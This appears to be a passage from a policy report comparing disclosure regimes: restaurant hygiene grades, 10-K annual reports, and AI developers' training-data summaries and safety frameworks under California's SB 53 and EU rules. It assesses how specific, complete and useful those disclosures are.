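The 20 percent health finding became famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61 percent of the debates they could identify. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the grades as a symbol of effective simplification, though they later doubted the 20 percent figure.

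Ho and colleagues found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state just before the period Jin and Leslie studied. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling when the grade cards were introduced, including in places that had not changed their restaurant rules. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles County and by 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

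The original statistical model had a separate flaw. It compared foodborne illness with other digestive disorders on the assumption that the two followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. But hospitalizations for foodborne illness were falling while those for other digestive disorders were rising. The table converts the estimates for 1995 to 1999 into percentages.

| Comparison | Estimated effect of mandatory grades on foodborne hospitalizations |
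|---|---|
| Los Angeles against the rest of California, original model | 27 percent fall |
| The same, with separate trends for the two kinds of illness | 18 percent fall |
| The same, also counting campylobacter, another common foodborne infection | 10 percent fall, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Los Angeles against the rest of Southern California, with separate trends | No change |
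| The rest of Southern California, treated as if it had introduced grades, original model | 24 percent fall |

The bottom row is the most damaging, because the original model shows a large benefit in counties that made no change. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospitalizations fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the region.

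Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the region covers ten counties and 55,000 square miles. Los Angeles also needed months to inspect its roughly 20,000 restaurants, yet in the model the full effect appears everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. The egg ranch is a much more plausible explanation for the drop in illness.

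The health benefit is therefore unproven but still possible, since the "no change" estimate is compatible with anything from an 18 percent fall to a 22 percent rise. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues explain that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospitalizations, so better statistical designs cannot reliably detect even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores.

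Later work supports the finding that customers react. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to get another.

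### Annual company reports

Listed companies in the United States file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is prose. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) analyzed 75,991 of these reports from 10,452 companies and found that the median length rose from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013.

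Most of the added text was uninformative. The researchers counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across companies that year, and as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. Both kinds of text roughly tripled. Word-for-word repetition within a report quadrupled, from 800 words to nearly 3,300. References to specific people, places, dates and amounts became rarer. After adjusting for changes in the companies, they fell by about 12 per thousand words over the period, against a median of 51.

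Dyer and colleagues then used software that sorts text by subject to see where the growth came from. Three of the 150 subjects accounted for nearly all of it: the fair value of assets, internal financial controls, and risk factors. Each grew sharply in the year a new requirement took effect. Company size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits did not explain the trend.

Companies wrote more on these subjects even when the requirement had little relevance to them, and what they wrote in those cases was especially generic. Fair value was a partial exception, apparently because companies had more freedom to say little when the amounts were minor. An agency could give AI developers the same freedom by letting them write "not applicable, because the model cannot run code" instead of three paragraphs about a risk that doesn't arise.

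Dyer and colleagues measured the wording of the reports but not whether investors made better decisions, and they decline to say whether the trends are bad. In a published discussion of the study, Miller (2017) also warns against strong conclusions from any single result. Repetition can help readers compare companies, because it is easier when both describe the same thing in the same words. But other research that Dyer and colleagues cite found that markets reacted more to specific risk disclosures, and that analysts assessed risk better with them, so the loss of specific detail is harder to defend than repetition.

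In 1998, the SEC introduced plain-English requirements to make reports easier to read. Reports became easier to read for about two years, then steadily harder again, apparently because new rules required more text.

### What the rule-writers controlled

None of the three laws could make readers care, but officials chose what readers would see.

| Choice | Toxic releases | Restaurant grades | Company reports |
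|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Pounds of each chemical | Inspection points, converted to a letter | Dollars in the accounts; none for most of the text |
| Format | Fixed form and public database | Standard card | Required subjects in the company's own words |
| Timing | Once a year | On display while customers choose | Once a year |
| Comparison | Between facilities, and between years if the list of chemicals stays the same | Between any two restaurants with cards | Easy for the accounts, hard for the prose |
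| Audience | Neighbors, activists and officials | Diners | Investors and analysts |

The unit in which companies must report determines what they try to improve. In Los Angeles, every restaurant inspection score from 90 to 100 earned an A, so a restaurant at 91 gained nothing by reaching 97, and an inspector could spare an owner losses by raising an 89 to a 90. Los Angeles could have printed the score beside each letter. The same problem would arise if a regulator labeled AI models "low", "medium" or "high" risk without publishing the test results.

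The format of a disclosure rule matters most where companies would rather write prose. California's list of topics for a safety framework is more like the SEC's risk-factor requirement than a grade card, and it may produce similar boilerplate. Fixed fields, such as those in Europe's documentation form, leave less room for boilerplate.

When people need a disclosure depends on how they will use it. A diner needs a restaurant's grade at the door, while a hospital committee needs a model card before it signs a contract. Neighbors of a chemical plant had more time but needed help with the data, and Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, put the figures on a website where people could look up local facilities. An agency can help such groups by requiring machine-readable data, as Illinois does for risk summaries.

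Comparing disclosures depends on everyone taking part and on stable definitions. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that when Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to post their grades online, they did so after only 58 percent of inspections. The EPA doubled its list of chemicals in the mid-1990s, which could distort comparisons between data from before and after the change. AI tests go out of date much faster than lists of chemicals, so an agency that replaces a test could require developers to run the old and new versions side by side for a year.

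### Where the comparison with AI weakens

People who read a restaurant's hygiene grade are also the ones who might get sick. The same is reasonably true of a hospital buying a sepsis alert, but not of buyers facing the catastrophic risks in a safety framework. A bank that wants a mortgage assistant has little commercial reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to a bioweapons maker. For these risks, the disclosure of toxic releases is a closer precedent, because most of the people in danger were not the factory's customers and had to influence it through politics, the press or property prices.

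There are also very few frontier developers. A diner put off by a restaurant's C hygiene grade can usually eat elsewhere, but a company that needs the most capable model may have only two or three suppliers. Having so few developers also makes a law's effects harder to study. Jin and Leslie could compare thousands of restaurants inspected at random times, but a study of five developers could hardly separate the effect of a law from that of other changes, such as a new chief executive.

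The readers of AI documents will often be experts, such as safety researchers and regulators who read technical documents for a living, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection about confused consumers is weaker here. But expert readers don't prevent empty text, since boilerplate in 10-Ks tripled even though professional analysts read them.

Severe harm from AI is rare, so the benefits of disclosure are nearly impossible to measure directly. Los Angeles had several hundred hospital admissions for foodborne illness a year, and researchers still could not settle whether restaurant grades reduced them. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2 percent a year and a disclosure law halved it, the chance of a decade without one would be about 90 percent with the law and 82 percent without it, so that is the most likely outcome either way. Researchers will have to look at earlier signs, such as near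 misses, delayed releases and safeguards that developers added after outsiders criticized a document.

Disclosing risk in a comparable form requires a unit of measurement, and there is no settled one for the risk from an AI model. Inspectors had a list of violations with a fixed number of points for each, and factories could at least weigh their chemicals. An AI agency can require test results, but these measure a model's ability rather than the danger it poses. A developer could improve its results without reducing the risk, just as a factory could report fewer pounds of solvent without becoming safer.

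## What AI developers have published under the new duties

California's frontier AI law has been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's documentation duties for four. That is too short a time to tell whether the rules have reduced accidents or made models safer, so researchers have mostly studied the documents themselves. Their work addresses whether a document exists, whether it covers the required items, whether its contents are specific, and whether anyone has used it.

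### Voluntary disclosure before the mandates

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides a baseline by scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing and energy. The others cover the model itself and what happens after its release, including usage policies and economic effects. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

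The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, how people use their models and the models' effects. They published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

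The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies, including xAI. But some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025.

The index came out in December 2025, just before California's law took effect and eight months before the EU could enforce its duties. It therefore mostly measures voluntary disclosure, and it shows that companies can withdraw information they chose to publish. Its main weakness is that it favors companies that cooperate with the researchers, since those that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. It also gives a point for publishing a fact whether or not an outsider can check it.

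### Whether the documents exist

EU law has required developers to publish training-data summaries for new general-purpose models since August 2025. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for these summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers. They also found a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the official template but didn't mention the legal requirement. The leading developers still had no summaries in March, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

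Enforcement began on August 2. Five days later the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December the lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing. The number of summaries had doubled, but the share of listed models with a summary fell from 66 to 63 percent. New releases and more thorough searching affect these figures.

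The table shows selected developers. It leaves out 16 summaries that the lab had found but not yet graded.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Summaries missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
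| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | None | None | 4 |
| Writer | 0 | None | None | 2 |

The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some models on it may not need a summary. The list includes GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but OpenAI may not have to publish a separate summary for Sol if it is a modified version of GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

IBM and Writer were among the top three companies in the Transparency Index, but the lab could not find an EU summary from either. A company can evidently disclose a lot about its models without publishing the summary the law requires, so ranking companies by documents published can give the opposite order from ranking them by facts disclosed.

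Less is known about California. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the compliance deadlines approached. No published study appears to have scored the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. Developers may put the contents of these reports in a system card, so a researcher would first have to work out which pages of a 200-page document are meant to satisfy the law. The EU's model documentation forms go to regulators and business customers, so outsiders cannot count them.

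### Whether they cover the required items

To judge coverage, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the EU template into 242 checks, with separate ones for a developer's name and its contact details, for example. Each answer earned full, half or no credit, and important items counted more. The transparency score reflects whether answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score reflects whether a reader can find and understand them.

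The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33 percent for transparency and 25 percent for usefulness. In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question.

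One evaluator scored each summary, and a second then checked the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence that the scores are reliable because the second evaluator did not score the summaries independently. The researchers couldn't inspect any developer's training data, so an inaccurate answer could earn full credit. A developer that truthfully ticks "no" in a section skips the follow-up questions. Bria AI got high marks partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which developers have to disclose very little in the template.

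Before California's law took effect, developers' safety frameworks already covered many of the topics it lists. METR found that all twelve frameworks published by December 2025 addressed accountability and the process for updating the framework, and that nine addressed how often the company would evaluate its models. A developer with such a framework may have needed to do little more than rearrange it to comply with the law's list of topics.

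### Whether the contents are specific

OpenAI's descriptions of its training data show what a detailed template can add. The company released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the EU duty began but a year before enforcement. The system card describes the training data in one sentence. Open Future, a digital policy group, reprints that sentence in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) and considers it largely consistent with OpenAI's earlier practice, so it can stand in for a description from before the duty. The other column comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published a month after enforcement began.

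| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | "publicly available on the internet" | Names Common Crawl; describes other datasets in general terms |
| Amount | Nothing | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Crawling | Nothing | Names the crawler, GPTBot, and dates the collection from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
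| Websites | Nothing | "legal and government resources" and other categories, but no domain names |
| Data from partners | "information that we partner with third parties to access" | Ticks "Other" instead of "yes" or "no" on commercial licenses; names no partners |
| User data | Information that users provide | Names ChatGPT and Codex as sources |
| AI-generated data | Nothing | Names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that produced it |

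The rule produced some useful disclosures and some uninformative ones. A website owner can now learn which crawler to block, and a researcher can see that OpenAI trains new models partly on the output of old ones. But OpenAI described the most relevant websites only by category, although the Commission's template calls for the top 10 percent of domains by name. A newspaper cannot tell from "general-interest sites" whether OpenAI scraped its site. The amounts are also less informative than they look, because each is given as the template's highest range, which has no upper limit.

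OpenAI is typical in this. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that none of the developers had named the specific websites they crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not state which version, so a rights holder could not tell which snapshot to search for her work.

The same company gave less detail under a looser rule, California's AB 2013. This training-data law, which xAI is challenging, lists topics to cover but has no official form. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalized. Developers seem more likely to name their crawlers when a template has a box for the name than when a rule only lists topics, though the EU's larger fines may also contribute to the difference.

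Safety frameworks are generally vaguer than the training-data summaries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and other researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

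Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. An agency could therefore demand much more specific frameworks while asking only for what at least one company has already done.

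The scores measure what companies wrote, not whether the promises were sensible or whether the companies kept them. A threshold set far too high could still earn good marks. SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest, since it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study describes the situation before SB 53. The researchers scored Anthropic's older voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the compliance framework Anthropic published for the new laws in December 2025.

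The Future of Life Institute published one report before California's law took effect and one after. The first, *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks, xAI and Meta a D+, and DeepSeek and Alibaba an F. By July 2026 the institute considered the five American companies' frameworks fuller but said they had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. This suggests that coverage has improved more than specificity, although letter grades based on four indicators are a coarse measure.

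### How frameworks have changed since January 2026

The closest thing to a study of frameworks under SB 53 is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examines how developers revise them. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments. For each material change, such as a new threshold or a weaker obligation, Zhu checked whether a reader could have learned of it from the developer's own account of the revision.

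Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly identified 140. For another 134, they named the general subject without saying what had changed or in which direction, and they left out the remaining 118. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In one, from June 2026, it replaced a numerical limit on a model's rate of dishonesty in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk. California's law requires a justification for material changes, so the missing account could be a violation if the law covers that document.

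Across all 12 pairs, developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed, but they also added 173 new ones. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 and covers more subjects than the previous framework. However, it weakened the commitment on one of the most important subjects by changing the company's response to a "high" risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", on the condition that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta disclosed this change in its change log.

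Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, saying it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California's law and the EU code both require a yearly review but allow more frequent ones, so a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

Anthropic's description of its security audits changed in a similar way. In its voluntary policy, the company had anticipated "independent testing with expert red-teamers" and audits of a sample of its controls. It dropped that passage in the February 2026 revision, and its compliance framework states that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This wording has more legal force but is less detailed. Anthropic also publishes a list of changes to the framework, but readers can't check it against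 the three earlier versions because the company has withdrawn them.

Developers failed to clearly identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions completed before January 2026 and 67 percent in the five completed after. This is weak evidence that SB 53 failed, because eight revisions are too few to show a trend and the later group includes Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the law does not govern.

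Another weakness is that no other person coded the documents independently. Zhu used versions of Claude for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, then decided the disputed cases alone. Agreement between the models was good on whether a change was material but weaker on how clearly the developer had announced it. Counting changed sections instead of changed commitments would also lower the overall share that developers did not clearly identify from 64 percent to 49 percent.

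### Whether anyone used them

None of these studies measures whether anyone uses the disclosures. The AI Accountability Lab's usefulness grade shows only whether a reader could act on a summary. So far the known readers are mostly researchers and watchdogs, such as the Midas Project, which relied on OpenAI's published framework to accuse the company of breaking California's law.

Blankvoort and colleagues sent their findings to the four developers whose summaries they had identified in January. Only the Apertus team, which already had the best score, had replied by the time the researchers wrote their paper. It said it would take the problems into account in its next summary, which is the response that disclosure laws are supposed to produce.

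People with the most reason to read the summaries may learn little from them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Many summaries are also hard to find. The lab's researchers were looking for them and knew the official title, yet they found some of the largest developers' pages almost by accident. OpenAI kept its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its other model documentation.

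Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central website for all the summaries. If the AI Office ran one, it could count visits and ask rights holders whether they found what they needed. It would then have the evidence of use that ONC lacked when it repealed the health software cards.

### How much of this to credit to the law

Developers published many of these documents before any law required them. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes publishing test results in a model or system card as common practice. CSIS found that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. Compliance with such laws will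 be high even if they change nothing.

A simple before-and-after comparison could also understate the effect of SB 53. Voluntary disclosure appeared to be declining in 2025. If the law stopped developers from withdrawing more information, their documents would look the same as before, and the comparison would show no benefit.

The law's effect is clearest in the EU training-data summaries. None of the six leading developers seemed to have one in January 2026, but most did by the first week of enforcement. The graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cover models released after the duty began, as one would expect if the companies published because they had to. Microsoft, however, has summaries for models as old as Phi-1. The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered more than the duty itself, which developers had largely ignored for months.

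The EU template restored some of the information that OpenAI once published voluntarily. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 named Common Crawl and gave its share of the training mix, which is more than the company disclosed about GPT-6 Astra.

Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Even a large gap would not show that signing made companies more open, because companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

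A better study would score the same developers before and after a duty began and compare them with developers the duty did not cover. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that few models exceeded SB 53's computing threshold, which leaves developers below it for comparison. But those companies are usually smaller or based in China, and many face the EU's duties. Comparing New York with California would not work either, because the same companies will probably publish one document for both.

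New York's DIGIT could create a fairer comparison within each document. Suppose it listed 20 facts for safety frameworks to disclose, required ten chosen at random in the first year, and required the other ten a year later. If developers had disclosed four facts in each group before the rule, and after the first year disclosed eight of the required ones and five of the others, the general trend would explain one of the four facts added to the required group, and the rule would explain the other three. Some developers might disclose all 20 at once to avoid a second revision. The study would then understate the rule's effect, but the public would get the second ten facts a year early.
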